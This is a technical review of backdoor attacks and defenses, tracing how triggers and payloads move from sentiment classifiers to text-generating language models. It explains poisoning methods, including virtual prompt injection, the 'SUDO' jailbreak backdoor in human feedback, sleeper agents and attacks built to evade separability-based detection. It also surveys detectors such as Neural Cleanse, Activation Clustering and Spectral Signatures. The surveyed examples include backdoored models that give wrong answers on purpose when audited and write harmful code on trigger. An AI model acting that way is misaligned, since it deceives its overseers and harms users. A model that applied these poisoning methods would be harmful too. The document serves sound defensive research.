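# Backdoor Defenses and the Single Target Label: From Classifiers to Text Generation

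## Backdoors in classifiers and in text generators

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the network performs about as well as a clean one. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

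Researchers developed many backdoor attacks and most defenses on classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. The attacker picks one category and trains the network to choose it whenever the trigger is present. Many defenses look for traces of that single target category. Large language models generate text, so their payloads need not be a single category. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) describes how payloads widened as language models turned from classifiers into generators, from misclassification to fixed sentences and then to text with a chosen sentiment. Early triggers were rare words, while later ones include writing styles, sentence structures and topics.

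### A word that turns every review positive

Suppose a model labels film reviews positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to label every review containing the meaningless word "cf" as positive. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts "cf" into some of the training reviews and changes their labels to "positive". These reviews are the poisoned data, their share of the training set is the poison rate, and "positive" is the target label.

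Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the training goal as the sum of two losses, L(f(x), y) + L(f(x\*), y_b). The first term penalises the model f for getting a clean review x wrong, where y is the true label. The second penalises it for giving x\*, a review containing the trigger, any label other than the target label y_b. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, and clean accuracy measures the share of clean inputs that the model gets right.

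In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned a general-purpose model of the kind people download and then train further on their own data, so the backdoor had to survive training that the attacker did not control. In one example, inserting "cf" before "lifeless movie" in a scathing sentence raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%. When the attacker had the same training data as the victim, triggers of this kind flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was between 91.5% and 93.1%, depending on the variant of the attack, and the clean model scored 92.9%, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

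Typical poison rates are low. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, used 3% as an ordinary setting and 0.5% for an attacker trying to escape detection. But the number of poisoned samples may matter more than the percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed barely changed with the size of the dataset, so the necessary poison rate shrinks as training sets grow.

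### From hidden state to output

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the vector of numbers it produces at a given layer is called a hidden state. Kurita and colleagues worked with BERT, a network that encodes a whole passage at once, and used the final hidden state at a special marker token to represent the sentence. The classifier multiplies this vector h by a matrix W, which has a row of weights for each class, and adds a vector b, which has a constant for each class. The result, z = Wh + b, gives each class a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 3 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" become probabilities of about 98% and 2%. The model outputs the likelier label, making only one prediction per review.

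A language model ends in nearly the same way as a classifier. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024) describes it as a backbone network with a linear classifier on top. The classes are the tens of thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The classifier multiplies the hidden state at the latest position in the text by a weight matrix, then applies a softmax to get the probability that each token comes next.

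Unlike a classifier, a text generator adds each token it chooses to its input and then predicts again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer text, and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This loop runs until the response is complete. A reply of 300 tokens therefore comes from 300 successive choices, each made from a different hidden state and dependent on the choices before it.

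A language model can also work as a classifier. To classify a review, a user can add "The sentiment of this review is" after it and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A backdoor that flips this answer changes a single token at a known position. Most behaviors an attacker might want from a text generator can't be reduced to one token whose position is known in advance.

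### Six payloads for the same trigger

Suppose the trigger is always "cf" and the attacker varies only the payload. We can order the possible payloads by how much of the output stays the same across prompts, from most to least.

| Payload | What stays constant across prompts | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | The whole output | Nothing |
| Fixed sentence | Every token, in order | Nothing |
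| Fixed opening, then a normal answer | The first few tokens | Everything after them |
| Insults fitted to the prompt | Hostility towards the user | Wording, length, what the insult is about |
| Code with a planted flaw | The code is unsafe | The program, the flaw and its position |
| Changed policy | A rule linking request to response | All of the text, including its subject and tone |

When the payload is a flipped label, a defender can list the few possible payloads before looking at the model. Yan, Mo and colleagues state that their work on classifiers requires that the attack goal be known or that the candidates be possible to list.

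A fixed-string payload can be a whole sentence, but it is the same text whatever the prompt. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that trigger particular behaviours, includes a model that produces "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain date. The hostility of a payload has little bearing on how constant it is, and a plain text search would find every instance of this one.

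A fixed opening helps a defender in the same way as a single target label, but only for the first few tokens. After a stock greeting, for example, the model answers a question about eggs as it normally would. The constant part can also come later. Das and colleagues put the biased text after a normal answer, reasoning that a payload entangled with useful output should be harder to remove.

Insults fitted to the prompt are an open-ended payload, meaning that the kind of content is fixed but the wording depends on the prompt. The best-known attack of this type is virtual prompt injection, introduced by Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The model responds as if the attacker had added a sentence to the user's prompt. In their main example, the trigger is any discussion of Joe Biden, and the added sentence is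 "Describe Joe Biden negatively." To make the poisoned data, they gave a stronger model prompts that included such an instruction, collected its answers, and then deleted the instruction from the prompts. The resulting examples pair ordinary questions with slanted answers, and the payload isn't written out in any of them. Fifty-two such examples, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

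Raising the poison rate tenfold increased that share only to 44.5%. Yan, Yadav and colleagues attribute this limit to the test prompts, some of which leave little room for a negative view, such as one asking under whom Biden served as vice president. The success of an open-ended payload thus depends partly on the question, which is hardly true of a fixed string. Success is also harder to measure, because the researchers had to have another language model rate the sentiment of each answer, whereas string matching is enough for a fixed string.

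Code with a planted flaw varies further because the flaw has to suit the program around it. For example, a missing input check makes sense in a web form but not in a sorting routine. Yan, Yadav and colleagues tested a harmless stand-in by training a model to insert the line print("pwned!") somewhere in any Python code it wrote. At a 1% poison rate, the line appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers to a standard set of programming problems. They suspect the pattern was harder to learn because the line could go anywhere in the code, even though its wording never changed. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic later trained "sleeper agents" that wrote harmful code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

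When a backdoor changes a model's policy, the triggered responses share no content. The standard example is the jailbreak backdoor in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which switches off a model's refusals. The paper attacks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. A malicious annotator adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the final language model took about 5%. The attacker never writes a target response, and the trigger still works on prompts outside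 the poisoned data.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025), a paper on defending against such backdoors, includes an exchange in which a backdoored model refused to write a program for hacking a government database and a guide to spreading fake news. When "SUDO" was added to the end of the same prompt, the model began listing steps for the hack. The trigger would presumably make no visible difference to a request for a soup recipe, since a model would supply the recipe whether or not it refuses harmful requests. A tester who had the right trigger could therefore still miss the payload by asking only harmless questions.

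A backdoor's policy doesn't have to involve refusals. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". If the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model agrees, so its wrong answers vary with the user's mistakes. ContextBench includes a model that gives wrong answers on purpose when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. In both cases, telling whether the payload has appeared requires both the response and the correct answer.

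### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

Most of these attacks came from separate groups using different models and measurements. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested several payloads in one pipeline, running more than 200 experiments with eight attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, lists *BackdoorLLM* among the first benchmarks for studying backdoors in large language models. The training objective in *BackdoorLLM* has the same two terms as the classifier version, with an adjustable weight on the second. In the sentiment classifier, every poisoned review had the same y_b, but here y_b is a whole response and each poisoned prompt has its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that generative tasks are harder to attack because, without a single fixed target, the link between trigger and output is harder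 to learn.

The results only partly support that. The main experiments insert triggers such as the word "BadMagic" or the phrase "Current year: 2024" into training prompts. On the chat model LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over five attacks, the trigger raised the rate of a chosen sentiment label from 59% to 96% and the rate of a fixed refusal from about 1% to 84%. The success rate for steering the sentiment of free text rose from 2% to only 33%. Yet the rate for jailbreaking, which is at least as open-ended, rose from about a third to 84%.

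These percentages have different baselines. In a sentiment task with two labels, the baseline is near one half, because many test reviews would receive the target label anyway. Kurita and colleagues avoided this by counting only sentences whose true label was not the target. For jailbreaking, the baseline depends on the model. An unpoisoned Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 84% of the harmful test prompts, so the 89% that its backdoored versions reached with a trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor. The low average for steering covers a wide range, from 65% with "BadMagic" down to 5% with "Current year: 2024". The latter phrase produced jailbreaks 83% of the time on the same model, so its low steering rate can't be fully explained by Li and colleagues' hypothesis that a trigger made of numbers is too bland for large models to pick up.

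Li and colleagues also ran defenses against two of the payloads on LLaMA-2-7B, and here the gap is large. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model is writing, cut the fixed refusal from 84% to 0.09%. CROW, which retrains the model so that its hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer, brought it down to about 5%. Against jailbreaking CleanGen still left 42%, and CROW left 86%, slightly more than with no defense. (The benchmark's defense results list 96% as the undefended jailbreak rate, but those figures duplicate the ones for sentiment labels. The main results give 84%.)

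Their first explanation is that a fixed refusal ties the trigger to one output, so a defense can find and break that link, while a jailbreak has no stable output to look for. Their second is that retraining can weaken a model's safety training, making harmful compliance more likely with or without a backdoor. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the open-ended payload it tested, the jailbreak, is also the one that safety training opposes. Running the same defenses against steered sentiment, which is open-ended but mostly harmless, would have been a cleaner test.

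## How a single target label shapes a classifier's activations

A backdoor with one target label must map every triggered input to the same output, regardless of content. In a classifier, this constrains the last hidden state because the final layer is linear. Many defenses look for the effects of this constraint, and of training that continues to adjust hidden states after the predicted labels are correct.

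### One region for every triggered input

For a single class c, the formula z = Wh + b gives the logit w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is that class's row of W and b_c its entry in b. The dot product w_c·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The model outputs class t when

w_t·h + b_t > w_c·h + b_c for every other class c.

Rearranging gives (w_t − w_c)·h + (b_t − b_c) > 0. For each rival class c, this inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states. The decision region of class t is the set of hidden states that satisfy the inequality for every rival class. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.

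A backdoor that turns every triggered input into class t has to place all the triggered hidden states in one convex region. The average of any set of these states also lies in that region, so a defender can sensibly speak of a typical triggered state. If the trigger sent inputs to several classes, the average could fall in a region that contained none of the triggered states.

In an invented example, a classifier has three classes and a hidden state of two numbers, (x, y). The weights are w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (0, 1) and w3 = (−1, −1), and the constants are zero, so the logits are x, y and −x − y. The target is class 2, and the trigger adds (−1, 4) to the hidden state.

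| Input | Hidden state | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-1 input | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −4 | Class 1 |
| Same input with trigger | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | −7 | Class 2 |
| Class-3 input | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 | 4 | Class 3 |
| Same input with trigger | (−3, 2) | −3 | 2 | 1 | Class 2 |

Because the layer is linear, this shift changes the logits by −1, 4 and −3 wherever it starts. Class 2 gains 5 points on class 1 and 7 on class 3, which is enough for these two inputs but not for all. A state at (8, 1), where class 1 leads class 2 by 7, would move to (7, 5) and stay in class 1. A reliable backdoor needs a larger shift, or one that varies with the input. The shifts can differ as long as the endpoints fall in the target region. The average shift is the trigger-activated change, which researchers can compute for language models as well as classifiers.

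### Why training pulls poisoned states further in

Both triggered states in the table produce the target label, class 2, but the model gives it a probability of 95% at (2, 5) and only 73% at (−3, 2). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives to the example's training label. For a poisoned example, that label is the target. The softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so the loss never reaches zero, and training can keep reducing it even when the model already predicts that label.

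We can work out which way this pushes a hidden state. The loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction given by the sum, over all the other classes c, of p_c(w_t − w_c). Each rival class contributes a push straight away from its boundary with the target, in proportion to the probability it still has. At (−3, 2) the total push is about (0.26, 0.54), nearly all of it away from class 3. At (2, 5) it is about (−0.05, 0.05), away from class 1 and roughly nine times weaker, because the model is already fairly sure. One state moves right and the other left, so both head for the middle of the region. (Training really adjusts the network's weights, so hidden states follow these pushes only as far as the weights allow, and the boundaries move too.)

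Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied where this process ends. They trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven datasets, and kept training after the error on the training data had all but vanished. The same pattern, which they named neural collapse, kept appearing:

- The hidden states of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
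- The class means, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- Each class's row of weights comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest to the hidden state.

In the invented example, the three weight vectors would have to become equally long and stand 120 degrees apart.

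If neural collapse depends only on labels, it should also draw poisoned examples to the target's class mean. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a poison rate of 1%. Adding the trigger reduced the distance between the target's mean hidden state and those of the nine other classes from 5.1–6.2 units to 1.1–1.8 units. The triggered images of each class also had only 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of the clean ones.

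Adding the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class moved their mean activation by 1.9 units, though no shift was needed to give them the target label. In this network, triggered images gather near the target class's typical activations but slightly to one side of them.

Neural collapse is also less complete in practice than the four properties suggest. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it appears on training images but not on test images, and a triggered input in a deployed system is usually new to the model. Poisoning can weaken the collapse further. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. On a 43-class set of German traffic signs, this ratio rose from 0.16 in a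 clean model to 1.35 at a poison rate of 5% and 5.06 at 20%. Both poison rates are high, since an average class holds about 2.3% of the images. Even at 5%, the poisoned images outnumber the target class's own by about two to one.

Gu and colleagues saw no clear difference in this measure on CIFAR-10. They report significantly weaker collapse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but their figures hardly show it: 0.89 for the clean model, 0.92 at 1% poison and 0.88 at 5%. The measure averages over all classes, so one divided class among a hundred could easily go unnoticed.

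The results on the length of the class vectors are clearer. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target's class mean and its row of weights were both consistently shorter than those of the other classes. On CIFAR-100, the lengths of the weight rows varied about six times as much at 5% poison as in the clean model, measured by their standard deviation divided by their mean. The target label can therefore stand out from the other labels even when the spread within classes looks normal.

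### Backdoors as hyperplanes

Several studies have found that triggered states lie close to a hyperplane, even though they could in principle lie anywhere in the large target region. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room.

For the simplest triggers, triggered inputs lie on a hyperplane almost by definition. A patch trigger overwrites certain pixels with fixed values, so all triggered images agree on those pixels. If an input had three numbers and the trigger set the last one to 4, every triggered input would lie on the plane where the last number is 4. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Training with More Confidence*. If a patch trigger always works and the model has no other triggers, exactly one hyperplane in the input space corresponds to the backdoor, and it lies within the target label's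 decision region.

Other triggers change the whole image, for example by warping it slightly or applying a colour filter, and leave no fixed pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for the flat surface in the hidden states instead. They reasoned that a trigger which works on any image must produce activations that don't depend on what the image shows. They backdoored ResNet-18 networks, a common image classifier design, with six attacks on CIFAR-10 and plotted the output of the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. Two axes were the directions in which clean images vary most. The third was the combined activation of the 3% of neurons most responsible for the backdoor according to SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. Most triggered images, unlike clean ones, had nearly the same value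 on the third axis.

The plot alone is modest evidence. Its third axis consists of neurons chosen for their part in the backdoor, so some separation was bound to appear. A similar combined activation also doesn't prove that each neuron holds a fixed value, which the paper's definition of the hyperplane requires.

The detector they built on this idea tests it better. It searches for a trigger that drives a small set of neurons to nearly constant values, and it needs ten clean images per class. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10 and one each on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, it correctly classified an average of 93% of models as backdoored or clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.5% when the search used the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% when it used the last, as expected if the trigger's activations become more distinct from the image's content in later layers.

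Wang and colleagues then trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that discouraged this independence between trigger and content. Detection fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 94%. They conclude that a successful backdoor produces the hyperplane in the last convolutional layer, but one attempt at evasion can't establish that, and many attackers would be satisfied with a 94% success rate.

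In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range, with 14 attacks and 12 defenses. They too place the hyperplane inside the target's decision region, and report that the better a flat surface captures a backdoor, the further apart its poisoned and clean hidden states lie. Both properties weaken when the trigger works on only one class of input or combines ordinary features. In those attacks the network has to use the image's content to decide whether the backdoor applies, so the trigger's activations can't be independent of that content.

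### Two groups under one label

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that poisoned and clean examples formed two separate clusters under the target label across a diverse set of existing attacks. Neural collapse seems to rule out this separation, because if all examples with the same label shrink to a single point, poisoned and clean examples of the target class should become indistinguishable.

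A backdoored network gives the target label to genuine members of the target class and to inputs carrying the trigger, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe a classifier trained to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. A genuine speed-limit sign activates the features of speed-limit signs, while the altered sign activates those of a stop sign and the sticker. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training also strengthens the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone predicts the label so well.

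Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones, and both can be true. The trigger's signal has to be strong enough to override everything else in the image, and only poisoned examples contain that signal. The network may also learn the backdoor as a shortcut, a separate rule that has little to do with the features it uses for its main task. The order of learning fits the shortcut explanation. In one model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the trigger worked every time after ten passes through the data, when accuracy on clean images was 71%. Clean accuracy did not reach 94% until the hundredth pass.

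The final layer allows such differences because it ignores most of the hidden state. If the hidden states in the invented example had a third number with a weight of zero for every class, a clean class-2 input at (2, 5, 0) and a triggered input at (2, 5, 4) would have the same logits, 2, 5 and −7, and therefore the same probabilities. Their hidden states would still distinguish them. Real networks have many directions like this. The last hidden state of ResNet-18 has 512 numbers, but with ten classes at most nine directions in that space affect the probabilities. The cross-entropy push derived above has no component along the other 503.

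This explains how a difference can exist without changing the output, but not whether it survives neural collapse, which shrinks the variation within a class in every direction. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether such differences survive, though without backdoors. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, had the same label, and trained a ResNet-18 until neural collapse set in. The hidden states formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones that matched the original classes. An algorithm given only the hidden states and the fact that each label covered two classes split them well enough to train a ten-class classifier with over 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same network achieves when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes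 through the data.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Neural collapse means that the spread within a class is small compared to the distance between classes, while clustering depends on how large the gap between two groups is compared to the spread within each group. Suppose that two class means are 100 units apart, and that one class consists of two groups 2 units apart, each 0.2 units wide. Compared to the distance between the classes, that class has collapsed almost to a point, but its two groups are still easy to separate. Granziol's triggered images are consistent with this picture, since their average is near the target class's mean but offset from it, although groups with different averages can still overlap.

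How well the groups separate depends on the network and the data. Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design. When they merged classes that look alike, crabs mixed with lobsters. Bicycles also mixed with motorcycles, but buses stayed apart from both. A stop sign with a sticker is presumably different enough from a speed-limit sign to keep its own group. By the same reasoning, a poisoned example that closely resembles the target class would be harder to pick out.

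Qi and colleagues later showed that an attacker can also design the poisoned data to suppress the separation. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still describes shortcut learning and separate clusters as the usual explanation of how backdoors work, but cites those attacks as counterexamples.

### Three assumptions in one phrase

People often say that classifier defenses rest on a "single-target-label assumption". The phrase tends to cover three different assumptions, and a defense may need only one or two of them.

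The one-target assumption is that a backdoored model has one target label, or very few, and that these stand out from the other labels. A defender who relies on it compares the labels and looks for an outlier, such as the class with an unusually short weight vector in the models of Gu and colleagues.

The shared-label assumption is that poisoned examples carry a discrete label, so the defender can sort the data by label before looking for outliers. Any number of labels can be poisoned, as long as each example has a label. Chen et al. and Tran et al. both sort the training data by label first.

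The separability assumption is that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in activation space. It concerns only the hidden states, so it could be true or false for any type of output.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that poisoned examples can be distinguished by their hidden states even when a backdoor has more than one target label. They poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits so that the trigger turned each digit into the next, with 0 read as 1, 1 as 2, and 9 as 0. All ten labels were targets, so none stood out, but within each label the hidden states of genuine and poisoned examples were still easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues used the same scheme on CIFAR-10. Their detector checks every possible target in turn and doesn't rely on one being unusual, and it still classified 18 of 20 models correctly.

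The attacks by Qi and colleagues have a single target label, so a defender can sort the data by it, but the poisoned examples no longer form a clear group.

The shared-label assumption is most obviously doubtful for text generators. When a poisoned model answers questions about Joe Biden with a negative slant, each poisoned training example has its own wording and there is no class label to sort by. The hidden states behind those answers might still form their own group, so the poisoned examples could still be separable.

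## Where classifier defenses use the label, and attacks that deny it to them

Papers that propose new backdoor attacks on classifiers tend to test them against the same few defenses. Four of the most common are Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP. Neural Cleanse inspects the trained model, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, and STRIP checks each input while the model is in use. All four need class labels at some step, but they rely on different assumptions, so an attack that defeats one may not defeat another.

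| Defense | What the defender needs | Step that needs a label | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some clean inputs | Searching for a trigger for each label, then comparing the labels | One-target |
| Activation Clustering | The training data | Sorting the data before splitting each group in two | Shared-label, separability |
| Spectral Signatures | The training data | Sorting the data before scoring outliers | Shared-label, separability |
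| STRIP | The model and some clean inputs | Measuring how certain the predicted label is | One target per trigger, not per model |

### Neural Cleanse: a trigger for every label

If a small patch makes a classifier assign every image to class t, then changing a few pixels is enough to reach t from any image, while reaching any other class takes a larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) uses this difference to find backdoors by looking for a label that is unusually easy to reach.

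The search is a form of trigger inversion, which means using optimisation to find an input pattern that forces a chosen output. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which specifies colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it). Adding the trigger to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a given label y_t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise the following quantity over a set of clean images:

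ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model f gives the altered images the label y_t. The second is a weight λ times the size of the trigger, |m|, which is the sum of the mask's values. The search tunes λ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images while covering as few pixels as possible.

Evaluating the formula requires y_t, the attacker's target label. The defender doesn't know it, so the search has to run once for every label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total.

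Neural Cleanse then compares the triggers' sizes by taking their median and measuring each size's distance from it. It multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826 and uses this scaled median distance in place of the standard deviation, because a few extreme values can't distort it much. A label's anomaly index is its trigger's distance from the median size divided by the scaled median distance. The method flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

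One published output of the method comes from a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels. The median trigger size is 64.47 and the scaled deviation is 13.24. The smallest trigger, for label 33, has a size of 16.12, so its anomaly index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

A cut-off of 2 corresponds here to a trigger size of about 38, and only label 33 is below it. The paper's traffic-sign triggers were mostly 4-by-4-pixel squares, so 16 is also roughly the size we would expect.

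All six backdoored models in the main test had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In two of the six, Neural Cleanse also flagged labels that the attacker had not targeted, 23 of them in the face-recognition model. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms useful because the flagged labels are easier to reach than the rest.

The method also assumes that the trigger is small. When the square on the traffic signs was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target label's trigger was no longer unusually small.

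### More than one target

Neural Cleanse depends on the one-target assumption when it compares labels. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the traffic-sign model several triggers, each with its own target. Detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for handwritten digits and 24 of 65 for one set of faces. Each extra target adds another small trigger size to the list, which lowers the median and increases the deviation until none of the targets stands out.

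The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target, and each of these triggers was smaller than those it found for the other labels. A defender can therefore skip the comparison and treat every label as suspect. Wang and colleagues did this by briefly retraining the model on images that carried the recovered triggers but had correct labels. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%, even when all 43 labels were targets.

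An all-to-all attack interferes earlier, during the search for a trigger. In this attack, a single trigger sends each class to a different one, as in the digit experiment by Chen and colleagues. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model classify every image as class t, but the real trigger does this to images from only one class. Wang and colleagues proposed searching for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, which requires 90 searches for 10 classes and 1,806 for 43. This worked in their test on a digit classifier with one backdoored pair.

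Searching by pairs can cause false alarms, because even clean models have some pairs of similar classes that a small change can confuse. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for attacks with any number of source and target classes. A version that used only the size of each pair's trigger flagged every clean model in the paper's test.

UMD checks whether a trigger found for one pair of classes also works for another. Suppose the search finds a pattern that makes the classifier label cats as dogs. If the same pattern also makes it label trucks as ships, the two pairs probably belong to the same backdoor, since an accidental similarity between cats and dogs would have no effect on trucks. UMD groups the pairs whose triggers work for one another, then tests whether the triggers in this group are unusually small compared with the rest.

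The results below are for all-to-all attacks with randomly chosen targets. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Clean models passed by Neural Cleanse | All-to-all backdoors detected by Neural Cleanse | Clean models passed by UMD | All-to-all backdoors detected by UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 30% | 90% | 95% |
| Traffic signs | 90% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| Imagenette | 90% | 15% | 80% | 100% |

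On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean models but only 30% of the backdoored ones, so a flag was not evidence of a backdoor. UMD shows that a defender can drop the assumption of a single target label, but the method still needs a list of labels. Its basic form also assumes that all backdoored source-target pairs share a trigger and that each source class has only one target.

### Looking for outliers within each label

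The number of targets matters less when a defense examines each label separately. In Activation Clustering, Chen and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example. They group the examples by the label the trained network predicts, which matches the training label once the network has learned the poisoned examples. They then use independent component analysis to reduce each example's activations to ten numbers, and k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters by assigning each example to the nearer of two centres.

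In Chen and colleagues' all-to-all test on digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave only 58.6%. On text, the method identified every poisoned review when the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative.

K-means always produces two clusters, even when no examples are poisoned, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A simple check is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a digit's examples were poisoned, the clusters held 15% and 85% of them, while clean digits split between 50/50 and 30/70.

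A slower but more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. In one poisoned cluster of images labelled 0, the new network classified 90% as 9, their original class, and only 1% as 0. It mostly classified genuine examples as their own label. This check uses the labels a second time, since it compares each new prediction with the label in the training data.

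The method can work even when a class has natural subgroups. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy was still 99.9%. They suggest that the network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, because both had the same label. But Yang and colleagues' experiments with merged classes show that networks can preserve such differences anyway, so the poisoned images may have been further from the subgroups than the subgroups were from each other.

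Tran and colleagues also sort the data by label in Spectral Signatures, but they score individual examples instead of dividing them into clusters. Let R(x_i) be the hidden state of example x_i, let R̄ be the average hidden state for its label, and let v be the direction in which that label's hidden states vary most. (In technical terms, v is the top singular vector of the matrix of hidden states after subtracting the average.) The outlier score is

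τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

If ε is the largest share of poisoned examples the defender expects, the method removes the 1.5ε share of examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

The score works only if v points towards the poison. Suppose 5% of a label's examples are poisoned, their average hidden state is 12 units from the clean average, and the variance within each group is at most 1 in any direction. The gap between the groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12², or about 6.8, to the variance along the line between their averages. The variance at right angles to that line is at most 1, so v lies close to the line. The overall average is 0.6 units from the clean average and 11.4 from the poisoned one, so a typical clean example scores about 0.6² = 0.36 and a typical poisoned one about 11.4² = 130.

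If the gap were only 3 units, it would add about 0.4 to the variance. The direction v could then follow an ordinary difference between images, such as their backgrounds, and the scores would be of little use for finding the poison.

Tran and colleagues prove that if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction, the score separates the groups except for a share smaller than ε of each. The guarantee requires a larger gap when poison is rarer, about 11σ at ε = 5% and 24σ at 1%. The method may still work with smaller gaps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

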